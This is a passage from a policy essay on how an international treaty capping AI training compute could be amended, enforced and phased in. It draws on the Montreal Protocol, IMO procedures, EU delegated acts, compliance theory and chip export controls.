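The parties must first try for consensus. If that fails, an adjustment needs two thirds of the parties present and voting, including a majority of the developing countries, which have later deadlines, and a majority of the rest. Suppose 100 developing and 50 developed countries vote. The adjustment needs 100 votes, with at least 51 from developing countries and 26 from developed ones. If all 100 developing countries but only 25 developed ones vote yes, the adjustment fails with 83% of the votes.

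The parties have never taken such a vote. They used adjustments to bring forward the end of CFC production in developed countries, first to 2000 and then to 1996, and agreed by consensus each time. The voting rule probably helped anyway, because a government without a veto can't block a change by refusing it and has to ask for something the others are willing to give.

A compute treaty could copy this for its thresholds, with one group for states that host large numbers of AI chips and another for all other states. But if the first group contained only the United States and China, a majority would require both, so each would have a veto.

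### Tacit acceptance and the Net-Zero Framework

Between 1966 and 1973, members of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, adopted six sets of amendments to the 1960 convention on safety at sea. None of them took effect, because governments were slow to ratify them. The IMO's newer conventions use *tacit acceptance*, which counts a government's silence as consent.

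Under MARPOL, the convention on pollution from ships, two thirds of the parties voting must adopt a change to a technical annex. Parties then have a set period of at least ten months to object. The change takes effect six months after that period ends, unless a third of the parties, or parties with half of the world's merchant tonnage, have objected. The annex on air pollution has about 108 parties, so objections from 36 would block a change. Under the older procedure, *explicit acceptance*, 72 parties would have to accept the change, with at least half of the tonnage between them.

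A single state can also opt out of a change by declaring in time that it doesn't accept it, but other parties can still apply the new rule to that state's ships in their ports. A compute treaty shouldn't copy the opt-out, because data centres don't travel to other countries, where the new rule could be applied to them.

The IMO's Net-Zero Framework strained the procedure much more than the usual technical updates do. It would set two standards for greenhouse gas emissions from ships' fuel, and ships that fell short would pay into a fund run by the IMO. *Who Gets to Tax the Seas?* (Zaritsky and Patrick, 2026) puts the cost at about $15 per American a year and argues that the United States objects mainly to a tax that its own treasury would neither collect nor spend. In April 2025, 63 states approved the draft and 16 opposed it, a majority of well over two thirds. The formal vote on adoption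 was due that October.

The adoption vote never took place. Several delegations demanded explicit acceptance, and then Saudi Arabia moved to adjourn for a year. The motion passed by 57 votes to 49, with 21 abstentions, according to CIMAC's *Extraordinary IMO MEPC meeting fails to adopt Net-Zero Framework* (2025). The 49 states that wanted to continue made up 46% of the yes and no votes, which, as a rough guide to how adoption would have gone, is well short of two thirds. Even if adoption had narrowly succeeded, objections might have annulled it afterwards, because states with half of the world's tonnage can annul an amendment by objecting, and Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands together register over 40%. The adjournment also delayed an unrelated measure, a pollution control area in the North-East Atlantic, according to DNV's *Decision on the IMO Net-Zero Framework delayed for one year*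 (2025), which is a reason to keep harmless updates out of a package that some states want to block.

A year later the framework was still under consideration, and talks in September 2026 left it largely intact, as Schuler (2026) reported in *IMO Net-Zero Framework Holds Ground After Latest Round of Climate Talks*. By the end of November, though, several delegations were arguing that mandatory payments fell outside the air pollution annex. The IMO then used the day reserved for the adoption vote for further negotiation instead, according to Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week* (2026).

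The talks ended on 4 December with a three-page outline and no legal text. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) describes a single emissions standard that would split into two at an unspecified date. Shipowners could invest in clean shipping projects instead of paying into the fund. The rules would take effect in 2029, two years later than planned, and even this version may not get enough votes.

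*Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* (Gao, 2026) reports that Arsenio Dominguez, the IMO's secretary-general, defended the decision not to vote, saying that forcing a decision could complicate later work on guidelines, verification and certification. This is a fair point, since the governments that lost the vote would still have to apply the rules to their own ships. But supporters have lost two years and part of the framework's substance by waiting, and the opposition hasn't softened. *IMO Defers Decarbonization Adoption With More Discussions Set for 2027* (The Maritime Executive, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that the head of the US shipping regulator threatened sanctions on ships and cargo from states that backed the framework. Tacit acceptance gets a change past governments that are slow or indifferent, but it doesn't help when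 a government is ready to punish others for voting yes.

### Delegated power in the EU

A *delegated power* lets an executive body change a specified part of a rule on its own, unless the lawmakers who gave it the power object. The EU used one for the dual-use list, and the AI Act contains another for its threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

Suppose the European Commission wants to halve that threshold. If it had to amend the Act, it would need approval from the European Parliament and a *qualified majority* in the Council, where the member states' governments vote. That means 15 of the 27 states, with at least 65% of the EU's population. Opponents can block the change with 13 states of any size, or with four that together have more than 35% of the population. Germany, France and Italy have about 47% of the population, but they would need a fourth state to block the change, even one as small as Malta,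 which has about 0.1%.

The Commission can change the EU AI Act's compute threshold by delegated act, without new legislation. Article 51(3), as adopted in 2024, requires it to do so when necessary to reflect the state of the art. Article 97 then gives Parliament and the Council three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three. If neither objects, the new threshold takes effect.

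| | Amending the AI Act | Stopping a delegated act |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs the votes | Supporters of the change | Opponents of the change |
| Votes needed in the Council | 15 states with 65% of the population | 20 states with 65% of the population |
| Votes needed in Parliament | Usually a majority of those voting | 361 of all 720 members |
| Germany, France, Italy and Malta together | Can block the change | Need 16 more states |

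Objecting to a delegated act in the Council requires 20 states, rather than the 15 needed to pass a law, because EU law sets a higher threshold when the Council isn't voting on a Commission proposal. Any eight states can therefore save the act. In Parliament, members who abstain or are absent in effect support the act. In July 2022, 278 members voted to reject a delegated act that classed some gas and nuclear power as sustainable investments, short of the 353 needed. Austria challenged the act in court and lost in September 2025.

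The Commission had not used its power to change the compute threshold by July 2025, when its guidelines for general-purpose AI models still gave 10²⁵ FLOP. It could also use that power to raise the threshold as more models pass it, and then the governments that want strict supervision would need 20 votes to block the change.

A delegated act can't change which activity triggers the duties. The present text arguably covers some models that companies only use internally, but the EU would have to amend the Act to cover more. An amendment can pass fairly quickly when few governments object. The Commission proposed the AI Omnibus in November 2025, and the ban it introduced on AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent applies from December 2026, according to the overview in the European Commission's *AI Act*.

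Scher and colleagues propose putting an Executive Council in charge of their agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. They reason that the agreement will be most flexible if few parties have to approve changes. The thresholds could change after the agreement took effect, and most other members would have little say over the new ones, which they would have to follow.

### Interpretive guidance

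A regulator or treaty body can also publish a new interpretation of the existing text without a vote by member states. The European Commission could tighten its one-third test for modified models this way. An objecting government cannot formally block the new interpretation, but a company can still challenge it in court.

Treaty bodies have limited room to change a rule through interpretive guidance when some members object. When Australia sued Japan over whaling in the Antarctic, it relied partly on resolutions of the International Whaling Commission. In 2014 the International Court of Justice declined to treat them as an agreed interpretation of the whaling treaty, because members had adopted many of them without Japan's support. Guidance under a compute treaty would have the same weakness when applied to a government that had voted against it. Guidance also has to stay within what the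 treaty's words can mean. It could settle whether two training stages count as one run, but it couldn't extend "training" to cover running a finished model.

### Consent and stale numbers

All the faster procedures make it easier for a government's obligations to depart from what it agreed to. A parliament that ratified a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP could find two years later that officials abroad had lowered it to 10²³. A tenfold cut can decide whether a country's only AI company survives, so calling it a technical update would be misleading.

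In 2006 an American appeals court held that decisions by the Montreal Protocol's parties on exemptions for methyl bromide, a pesticide, were political commitments that American courts could not enforce. The judges thought that treating the decisions as law would raise the question of whether Congress may give lawmaking power to an international body.

A compute cap left at the same number also loosens as algorithms improve, without any parliament voting for the change. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, after two years a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would permit models as capable as those that originally took 8 × 10²⁴. Under MARPOL's timetable, an amendment takes effect at least 16 months after adoption, and in that time a cap could become four times looser.

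This reply seems stronger than the objection for numbers and product lists. It doesn't justify letting officials extend a rule to new activities or groups of people, since a rule's scope doesn't become outdated in the same way. EU law makes a similar distinction by limiting delegated acts to "non-essential" elements of a law.

The AI Act adds a time limit. The Commission's power runs for five years and then renews itself unless Parliament or the Council opposes this, and either can revoke it at any time. The Commission must also consult experts from the member states before it acts. Under the Montreal Protocol, scientific and technical panels report at least every four years, so the parties have an independent assessment when they consider an adjustment. A compute treaty could combine these safeguards:

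> The technical body may raise or lower the threshold by up to a factor of ten within any two-year period, after publishing the advice of an independent scientific panel. The change takes effect after 90 days unless a majority of the parties object. This power lapses after five years if a majority of the parties vote to end it.

With an eightfold drift every two years, a limit of a factor of two would leave the threshold further and further behind, though it would look safer. If keeping the power required a consensus every five years, one government could end it by waiting.

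### Choosing a route

| Route | What an objecting state can do | Typical time | Use it for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | Block the change for everyone | No limit | Basic aims and voting rules |
| Amendment with ratification | Stay under the old text | Over two years from adoption (Kigali) | New activities, such as inference |
| EU legislation | Block it with three other states, if the four have over 35% of the population | About a year from proposal, if few object | Changing what triggers the AI Act's duties |
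| Majority adjustment | Find enough allies to defeat it, or leave the treaty | Six months from notice | Thresholds and deadlines in a treaty |
| Tacit acceptance | Find enough allies to defeat or annul it; under MARPOL, also opt out alone | At least 16 months from adoption | Methods for counting compute |
| Delegated power | In the EU, find 19 other states with enough population, or a majority in Parliament | About six months (EU dual-use list) | Thresholds and chip lists that need frequent updates |
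| Interpretive guidance | Dispute it in court; in a treaty, ignore it | Immediate | Ambiguous terms, such as what counts as one training run |

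## Persuading reluctant states to join and stay

A vote can change the rule only for states that have joined, and a state that keeps losing votes may leave. Governments hold back for different reasons, so an offer that persuades one may not persuade another.

The most obvious reason for a state to be reluctant is that a training cap could slow its fastest-growing industry or deny its army a weapon. A government that distrusts its rivals might accept the cap if it were sure that they would too, but it can't see into their data centres. Some governments agree with the rule but lack the people to apply it. A ministry that has to count H100-equivalents needs staff who can identify the hardware in a server hall, a law that lets them in and a budget.

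Negotiators can test a government's stated reason for resisting by offering to remove the obstacle. The stated reason alone isn't much help, because a staff shortage is less embarrassing to admit than a plan to overtake the neighbours. If a ministry says it has no inspectors but turns down trained ones offered for free, it probably has another reason. If a government says it can't trust its rivals, negotiators can offer inspections on both sides. A government that wants inspectors in its rivals' data centres but not in its own has secrets or plans to protect.

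### Can't comply or won't comply

Scholars have long disagreed about which of these reasons explains why states fail to keep treaties they have signed. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) assumes that states tend to keep their word. Chayes and Chayes reason that negotiators have already written their countries' interests into the text, and that officials follow rules by habit because recalculating every decision takes time. They concede that nobody can prove this by counting, since there is no sensible way to weigh Iraq's respect for the Turkish border against its invasion of Kuwait.

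Chayes and Chayes mostly blame non-compliance with treaties on vague wording, a lack of capacity and the time that large changes take. Four years after the signing of the Montreal Protocol, only about half of its members had fully reported their consumption of CFCs. A group of experts found that most of the others were developing countries that couldn't produce the figures without technical help. Rich states can lack capacity too. Iraq bought from suppliers in the United States and West Germany for its secret nuclear programme, although those countries' export controls were presumably among the best. Chayes and Chayes therefore prefer to manage non-compliance with help, clearer rules and discussion. They argue that sanctions are costly, hard to organise and of doubtful use.

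Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, reply that states have a good record of compliance because they sign easy treaties that they expect to keep. The American-Soviet arms agreement SALT II, for example, allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70%. Downs and his co-authors call a treaty *deep* if it makes states depart far from what they would have done without it, and they argue that deeper treaties need larger punishments.

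In one illustration, two states with tariffs of 100% agree to cut them. Either can cheat and gain for one period, after which the other suspends the treaty. If the agreed cut is 5%, a suspension of two periods is enough to deter cheating. Larger cuts need longer suspensions, and above about 37% cheating is worthwhile even if the other side never cooperates again. The exact figures depend on the assumptions, but the ceiling matters for anyone drafting a compute cap because some treaties may require cuts too deep for any available punishment to enforce.

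The theory does not easily explain some arms treaties of the 1980s and 1990s that required deep cuts but had no provisions for punishing violations. Downs and colleagues suggest that these cuts seem deep only when compared with the behaviour of a Soviet system that was disappearing. This explanation fits the later treaties better than the 1987 ban on intermediate-range missiles, which the Soviet Union signed four years before it collapsed.

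If states break the rules because they lack the capacity to follow them, the violators should mostly be poor, and help should lead them to comply. If the cause is temptation, capable states should also break the rules when they gain from it, and help should make no difference. The missing CFC reports fit the first pattern. Fishing agreements fit the second, because rich countries that could have monitored their fleets chose not to while others were overfishing.

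Oil tankers are the most instructive case. From 1954 to 1978 an international rule limited the oil that tankers could discharge at sea, but tankers discharged three to thirty times the limit or more. MARPOL then required tankers to have separate ballast tanks, and almost all complied, even though the tanks cost money and took up cargo space. Inspectors could see whether a ship had the tanks, and ports could detain a ship that lacked a certificate, which cost the operator about $20,000 a day. Violations became easier to see and more expensive at the same time, so the case is evidence for both schools and doesn't settle the argument between them.

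Most practitioners will want to use both assistance and enforcement. Tallberg (2002), in *Paths to Compliance*, found that EU states failed to comply both because they were unable to and because they were unwilling to. The Commission starts with money, extra time and guidance, then moves on to court proceedings and finally sanctions. Tallberg concludes that assistance and enforcement work better together than alone.

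The right mix of measures for persuading a state to join and stay in a compute treaty depends on the state. In most countries, no company trains a model with anywhere near 10²⁴ FLOP, so a cap there would forbid almost nothing, and the main obstacles would be a lack of staff and money. The same cap would restrict the United States and China about as much as any treaty could, so help with paperwork won't persuade either of them.

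### The joining condition

A government that follows its own interests will join if

benefits inside − compliance costs + transfers ≥ payoff outside − cost of exclusion.

A state that joins benefits mainly from other states' restraint. It may also receive transfers, such as money or chips, and it avoids the losses that members impose on states that stay out. A non-member can still free-ride, since it is also safer if everyone else trains smaller models.

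Suppose a state expects benefits of 3 and compliance costs of 8 if it joins, and a payoff of 2 if it doesn't. Joining is worth 3 − 8 = −5, which is 7 less than staying out. To close that gap, transfers and exclusion costs must total at least 7. Members could offer the state chips worth 4 if it joins and restrict trade worth 3 to it if it doesn't. They can't count the same chips twice, once as a gift to members and again as a loss to non-members.

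Negotiators can also shrink the gap before they try to fill it.

| Change | New value | Transfers and exclusion costs still needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 7 |
| Lighter duties | Compliance costs fall from 8 to 5 | 4 |
| Better inspection of rivals | Benefits inside rise from 3 to 5 | 5 |
| No treaty unless this state joins | Payoff outside falls from 2 to 0 | 5 |
| All three | | 0 |

The inspection row shows how distrust lowers the value a state places on the treaty. If rivals' restraint is worth 6 to the state and it thinks they are as likely to cheat as to comply, it will value the treaty at 3. Inspections that raise its confidence in their compliance to five in six raise that value to 5, even if no rival changes its behaviour.

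Membership has to remain more attractive to a state than leaving, not just when it signs but every year afterward. A grant paid in advance gives a state no reason to stay once it has spent the money, and exclusion hurts a country less as it learns to make its own chips. *Long-Term Climate Treaties with a Refunding Club* proposes that members of a climate agreement pay into a common fund at the start and get money back over time according to how much they cut emissions. A compute treaty could similarly renew members' access to chips or models each year.

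### Sharing compute, money and expertise

Access to compute is the natural thing to offer a government with hardly any data centres. Participants in November's Barbados summit proposed providing it through regional pools of chips. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly promises states access to civilian nuclear technology if they give up nuclear weapons. But a state can still have the technology after it stops keeping the promises it made to get it. India, which never joined the treaty, made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

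Chips shipped abroad carry the same risk, and a state that has them loses less if it is later excluded. Cloud access and access to finished models are safer to share because the supplier can end them within hours. The recipient knows this, so it will value cloud access less than having the chips.

One simple way to persuade reluctant states is to offer them money. According to Chayes and Chayes, the Montreal Protocol was the first treaty whose parties committed to cover a significant part of developing countries' extra compliance costs. Payments could also make an agreement much larger. *Climate Clubs, Participation and Efficiency* (Dutta and Mateen, 2025) presents a mathematical model in which at most three countries join a climate agreement without transfers. Half of all countries join if members can pay non-members, and full participation becomes possible if non-members can pay as well.

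Most states in a compute treaty would need small payments, since a country with two large data centres needs only a handful of trained inspectors. In another model, from *Reward and punishment in climate change dilemmas*, rewards worked best while few parties cooperated, and punishment became useful after cooperation had spread, which suggests paying states early. But governments that would have joined for nothing then learn to feign reluctance. Paying only for specified expenses, such as inspectors' salaries, limits this.

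### Lighter duties, and the American exemption from the minimum tax

The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries later deadlines and let producers elsewhere make somewhat more CFCs to supply them. It also included a concession for the Soviet Union, whose five-year plan included new factories. Article 2(6) of *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) let a state add the output of factories already under construction or contract to its 1986 baseline. The factories had to be provided for in national legislation before 1987 and finished by the end of 1990, and the country's consumption could not exceed half a kilogram per person. The Soviet Union could therefore keep its planned factories, and the other parties knew the limits of the concession in advance.

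A compute treaty needs similar ceilings. It could let states with few chips file a short yearly declaration instead of admitting inspectors, but the full duties should begin once a state's chips exceed a stated number of H100-equivalents. Otherwise companies would move their data centres to the states with the lightest reporting requirements.

Powerful states can also win lighter duties, as the United States did in January 2026. The global minimum tax, which most of the world's governments agreed on in 2021, is meant to make large multinational companies pay at least 15% in every country where they earn profits. If a country taxes a company's profits at less than that, three rules determine who collects the difference:

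- A *domestic top-up tax* lets the country where the company earned the profits collect it.
- The *income inclusion rule* lets the country of a parent company collect it on the profits of subsidiaries abroad.
- The *undertaxed profits rule* lets other countries where the group operates collect whatever is still missing.

When President Trump took office in January 2025, he declared that the global minimum tax deal had "no force or effect" in the United States, according to the Albany Advertiser's *Global minimum tax deal update backed by 145 countries* (2026). Republicans in Congress then drafted higher taxes on investors from countries whose taxes they considered unfair. They dropped the plan in June after the G7 agreed to exempt American groups. On 5 January 2026 the 147 countries and jurisdictions in the negotiations put the exemption into effect, as the OECD announced in *International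 community agrees way forward on global minimum tax package*. The stated reason was that American law already taxes domestic and foreign profits robustly enough, according to Mayer Brown's *OECD Pillar Two Side-by-Side System and New Safe Harbors* (2026).

The other governments exempted groups with an American parent from the income inclusion rule and the undertaxed profits rule for financial years from 2026 onwards. American groups still have to pay domestic top-up taxes, according to EY (2026). The package also left their obligations for 2024 and 2025 in place, according to Bloomberg Government's *'Side by Side' Global Tax Deal Tests Pillar Two's Staying Power* (2026). The OECD will review whether the arrangement puts other countries at a disadvantage. The exemption is formally open to any country with sufficiently robust taxes, but the United States was the only one that qualified when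 A&O Shearman's *The side-by-side package and the global minimum tax* (2026) was published.

Suppose an American group earns $100 million in a country that taxes it at 5%. It pays $5 million, $10 million less than the minimum. If that country has a domestic top-up tax, it collects the $10 million, as it would have before the deal. If it doesn't, no other country can now collect that $10 million under the minimum tax, although the group may owe something under American law.

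Only the part that a host country can enforce without Washington's help survived. Deployment rules, such as the EU's for American models sold in Europe, can be enforced in the same way. But exempting American companies from a training cap would leave little of it, because much of the world's largest-scale training takes place in the United States. China would then have no reason to accept what remained. For duties to test models or report incidents, however, a treaty could recognise a sufficiently strict American law as equivalent. This would let an American president say that no foreign body regulates American companies.

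### Waiting for the key states

A treaty, like an amendment, can wait to take effect until the states that matter have joined. This protects early signatories and keeps holdouts from free-riding on a treaty that is not yet in force. The Montreal Protocol required 11 ratifications from parties accounting for two thirds of 1986 world consumption of the chemicals it controlled. It began with 46 countries, including the United States, France, Germany and Japan, and reached every country in 2009, according to the Climate Leadership Council's *An International Climate Success Story*.

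Letting a treaty take effect once its members host a set share of the world's AI compute is more flexible than requiring named states to join, the rule that has kept the nuclear test ban from taking effect. But the share chosen determines which states can block the treaty. Suppose the United States hosts 70% of the world's AI compute, China 15% and all other states 15%. A treaty that requires two thirds of the total can't take effect without the United States, but it can without China. China's membership is essential only if the requirement is above 85%. At 90%, any group of smaller states with more than 10% between them could also hold up the treaty and demand concessions in return for signing.

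If the aim is to bind both the United States and China, it is simpler to name them and require a modest share from the rest. This gives each a veto, but each already has one in practice because neither would accept a cap without the other.

### Trade limits on non-members

The Montreal Protocol also made staying out expensive. Under UNEP's *Article 4*, members had to stop importing CFCs and halons (chemicals used in fire extinguishers) from non-members in 1990 and stop exporting to them in 1993. Members also had to list products containing these chemicals and, unless they objected to the list, ban imports of those products from non-members. A non-member that made refrigerators with CFCs therefore risked losing foreign customers as well as foreign supplies of the chemicals.

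Two further clauses deserve copying. The first let a non-member keep trading if the parties found that it fully complied with the limits and had submitted data to show it. The ban therefore punished conduct, and a government that disliked joining treaties could avoid it by meeting these conditions. The second treated a member that had not accepted the limits on a newly added chemical as a non-member for that chemical. In a compute treaty, the second clause would put pressure on states that had joined but refused to ratify a tighter cap.

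*International Trade and the Montreal Protocol*, a study by Duncan Brack, concluded that the treaty's trade provisions contributed significantly to attracting members. Their effect is hard to measure because the treaty also offered money, and substitutes for CFCs were becoming available. Downs and colleagues cite research suggesting that polluters were already prepared to make the early cuts. If so, the threat of lost trade only had to change countries' behavior a little, and a compute cap would need a stronger incentive.

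In *Climate Clubs*, the economist William Nordhaus (2015) tried to work out how strong an incentive states need to join a demanding treaty. His model divides the world into 15 regions. Members of a climate club must charge at least an agreed price for carbon emissions, and they charge the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members. Each region joins only if it benefits. Nordhaus tested four carbon prices, from $12.50 to $100 per ton, with tariffs from zero to 10%.

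Without a tariff, no region joined at any carbon price. His example for the United States shows why. It assumes a carbon price of $25 and that all other high-income countries are already in the club. The figures are net benefits in billions of 2011 dollars per year.

| Tariff on non-members | United States joins | United States stays out | Advantage of joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1.2 | 7.0 | −8.2 |
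| 4% | 35.5 | −8.6 | 44.1 |

With no tariff, the United States does better by letting others cut emissions. The 4% tariff costs it $15.6 billion if it stays out. If it joins, it gains $36.7 billion because it can tax imports from the remaining non-members. The total of $52.3 billion is far more than the $8.2 billion needed to satisfy the joining condition.

At target carbon prices of $12.50 and $25, low tariffs brought in most or all regions. At $50, a 5% tariff was almost enough to reach the target worldwide. At $100, even a 10% tariff didn't bring everyone in. Most regions preferred to pay it, which left the club too small for exclusion to hurt them much. At medium tariffs, the average carbon price worldwide was lower with a $100 target than with a $50 target. A compute treaty could fail in the same way if its first cap were so strict that only states without an AI industry accepted it.

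Participation also varied by region. Across the 40 combinations that included a tariff, Canada joined in 88%, the EU in 83%, the United States in 70%, China in 63%, India in 53% and South Africa in 45%. The regions that joined least often were mostly those whose economies emit a lot of carbon relative to their output. The equivalent for compute would be a country whose growth or military plans depend heavily on training large models.

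Some of the model's assumptions fit compute badly. Nordhaus's tariff makes money for the countries that impose it, which gives them a reason to keep it. A ban on chip sales costs the seller revenue, so the seller will lobby to end it. Nordhaus also assumes that no country retaliates, and proposes amending trade law to forbid retaliation. But in 2025 China answered American tariffs with export controls on rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and many electronic parts.

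A tariff on AI services alone would provoke less opposition, but it would also achieve less. Nordhaus found that tariffs based on the carbon content of imports did little to attract members. American coal plants, for instance, emit a great deal of carbon, but the country exports less than 1% of its electricity, so such a tariff would barely affect them. Similarly, a government that wants AI for its own economy and army could ignore a tariff on chatbots. To influence a large state, the agreement's members would have to threaten trade unrelated to AI, and few would risk that for a compute cap.

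### What Washington and Beijing object to

Neither the United States nor China signed the September 2026 Call, but their objections to binding rules have little in common.

American officials object to the economic cost of regulation and to the idea of an international regulator. Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off. That September, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI". Both objections reflect a fear that China would catch up while American companies waited for permission.

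The United States has the highest compliance costs in the joining condition, because a cap takes the most from whichever country is ahead. Transfers would not persuade it, since no one can offer it chips or money that it lacks. Exclusion is not much of a threat either, because the leading chip designers are American and the tax dispute showed that Washington resists pressure from its allies. The remaining benefits of joining are mostly reliable limits on China. Inspections in Chinese data centres and a treaty that takes effect only when China joins would be worth more to an American president than any concession from Europe.

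The duties could also be lighter. The treaty that Scholefield and colleagues propose would let companies train models above its compute threshold unless audits found unacceptable risks. An American government that doesn't expect such findings would see little burden in signing, at least until the first pause in training.

China accepts regulation more readily, and already requires companies to register many AI services with the state before offering them to the public. It complains instead about who makes the international rules and who gets the technology. The Global AI Governance Initiative, which Beijing published in October 2023, says all countries have an equal right to develop AI and opposes exclusive groups that hold others back. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and proposed a world AI cooperation organisation.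 These complaints are obviously aimed at American chip controls.

A training cap might suit China better than these speeches suggest. It would stop American companies from using their larger supply of chips to train ever bigger models, while Chinese laboratories have become good at training with less compute. But a cap on training alone would still let the United States run many more copies of the permitted models, so Beijing would probably also ask for limits on hardware or for more chips.

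Equal status is the easiest thing to offer China. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues gives it a founding seat on the Executive Council alongside the United States. Offering more chips would be harder, because it would make the treaty less attractive to Washington. Both governments might accept Chinese access to chips in monitored data centres outside China, although Beijing would dislike depending on it. Access to foreign chips may also be losing its value to China. In 2025 Chinese regulators told large technology companies to stop buying one of the Nvidia chips that they could still legally get, apparently to help domestic manufacturers. As China's own chips improve, the promise of access and the threat of exclusion will both influence Beijing less, so the terms available now may be better than those available in five years.

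China has a capacity problem too, even though its central government is strong. Local officials want successful AI companies in their own cities and may protect them from inspectors. During the campaign against air pollution that began in 2013, some local governments in northern China under-reported emissions until Beijing sent its own inspection teams. Foreign inspectors would need to work with the central government and visit sites without relying on local officials. China has set a partial precedent by opening some civilian nuclear facilities to the International Atomic Energy Agency, but it chooses which ones.

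Since neither government is close to accepting a cap, a treaty could start with shallower commitments. The ozone agreements began in 1985 with a convention that required little more than cooperation on research and information. The Montreal Protocol's 50% cut in CFCs came two years later, and the complete phase-out after that. Chayes and Chayes describe this as a common way to build a treaty. A compute treaty might begin with yearly declarations of large clusters and a few reciprocal visits, which would require little of either side and give each some evidence about the other. The cap would still be a deep commitment, and Downs and colleagues would expect both governments to ask what would happen to a state that cheated before they signed it.

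## Setting transition periods

A government that dislikes a rule but can't defeat it will usually ask for more time. A *transition period* is a fixed time between adopting a rule and applying it. It is an easy concession because it costs no money and leaves the text of the rule intact. Some delay is also necessary, because parliaments have to pass laws, ministries have to train inspectors, and somebody has to write the technical standards that define compliance. Data centres may also need new equipment, such as tamper-proof cameras.

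The drawback of a transition period is that the conduct the rule targets stays legal until a date everyone knows in advance. An extra year before a ship fuel standard takes effect means one more year of dirty fuel. The damage from delaying a cap on AI training lasts longer, because a company can keep using a model it finished the day before the deadline.

### What a year's notice costs

Suppose a treaty adopted today caps training at 10²⁶ FLOP, starting in 12 months. An operator with 100,000 H100s gets about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second out of them, so in a year it can perform

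4 × 10¹⁹ × 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

That is enough for twelve runs at the cap, but those runs will still be legal after the cap takes effect, so the operator has no reason to hurry them. It would do better to spend the whole year training a single model with more than twelve times the compute the cap will allow, which no newcomer could lawfully match. The notice may even cause training that wouldn't otherwise have happened so soon. If new deliveries double the operator's chips halfway through the year, the year's total rises to 1.9 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

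Two kinds of clause reduce this. From the day of adoption, a *standstill duty* forbids anyone to exceed the present level. An *interim limit* is stricter than the present level but looser than the final rule. The table is for an operator whose largest model so far took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train and whose number of chips stays the same.

| Rule during the transition | Largest new model (FLOP) | Total training (FLOP) |
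|---|---|---|
| 12 months, no limit | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 1.3 × 10²⁷ |
| 12 months, standstill at 5 × 10²⁶ per model | 5 × 10²⁶ | 1.3 × 10²⁷ |
| 12 months, interim limit of 2 × 10²⁶ per model | 2 × 10²⁶ | 1.3 × 10²⁷ |
| 12 months, training budget of 3 × 10²⁶ per operator | 3 × 10²⁶ | 3 × 10²⁶ |
| 3 months, no limit | 3.2 × 10²⁶ | 3.2 × 10²⁶ |

A one-year transition with a training budget allows about as much training as three months with no limit, and it gives officials nine more months to prepare. A budget is harder to check than a limit per model, since inspectors would have to meter everything the operator trains. A limit per model is probably enough if the treaty's final rule is also a limit per model.

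The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties already imposes a weak standstill duty. A state that has signed a treaty but not yet ratified it must not defeat the treaty's object and purpose. A government could argue for years about whether one large training run violates this duty, so a compute treaty should set a numerical limit on the size of training runs.

A freeze also has to limit the right quantity. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union froze the number of their long-range missile launchers for five years while they negotiated a fuller agreement. The freeze did not limit warheads, and both sides put more of them on each missile. A freeze on training compute would similarly leave companies free to buy chips.

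### Stockpiling before export controls

Chip buyers have repeatedly rushed to beat a deadline. In August 2023 the Financial Times reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered $1 billion worth of Nvidia's A800 chips, about 100,000 of them, for delivery that year, and another $4 billion worth of chips for 2024. The companies feared that Washington would soon restrict the A800 too. In processing speed, 100,000 A800s equal about 32,000 H100s, and they could perform 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year.

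Washington restricted the A800 that October. The new rule gave exporters about a month's notice, but six days after announcing it, the government told Nvidia that it applied immediately to the company's main AI chips. Nvidia could no longer legally deliver much of the 2024 order.

The Dutch government gave longer notice. In March 2023 it announced controls on some of ASML's chip-printing machines and required licences from September. Until the end of the year, ASML could still ship under licences it already held. China's share of ASML's machine sales grew from 8% in the first quarter of 2023 to 46% in the third, and ASML's revenue from China rose from €2.9 billion in 2022 to €7.3 billion in 2023. ASML said it was working through old orders, many of them for machines that the controls didn't cover, so stockpiling explains only part of the increase.

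The figures for memory are larger. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in April 2025 that Huawei had obtained 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory before American controls took effect at the end of 2024. Huawei's Ascend 910C chip uses eight stacks, so the stockpile would be enough for 1.6 million chips, or roughly 1.3 million H100-equivalents, if Huawei could get the other parts.

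The Chinese companies ordered their A800s before the rule against the chips existed, and four months before Washington announced the memory controls, Reuters was already reporting that Huawei and Baidu were buying memory. A shorter official notice period would not have prevented either set of purchases. Stockpiling can begin as soon as buyers believe a rule is coming. For a treaty, that means during the negotiations, which governments can't keep secret for long.

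A single government can restrict chip exports without notice. The United States did so in April 2025, when it began to require licences for Nvidia's H20, and Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion for chips and parts it could no longer use. Treaty negotiators can't act without notice, but they can base limits on a date in the past. For industrial countries, the Montreal Protocol measured cuts in CFCs against consumption in 1986, the year before governments signed it, so no country gained a larger allowance by using more during the talks. A compute treaty could base each operator's interim limits on the chips it had a year before negotiations opened.

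### The phases of the EU AI Act

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, but its duties were phased in on different dates. The AI Omnibus (also called the *Digital Omnibus*), a 2026 amendment, moved some of those dates.

| Part of the Act | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| First eight banned practices | February 2025 | unchanged |
| Duties for new general-purpose models | August 2025 | unchanged |
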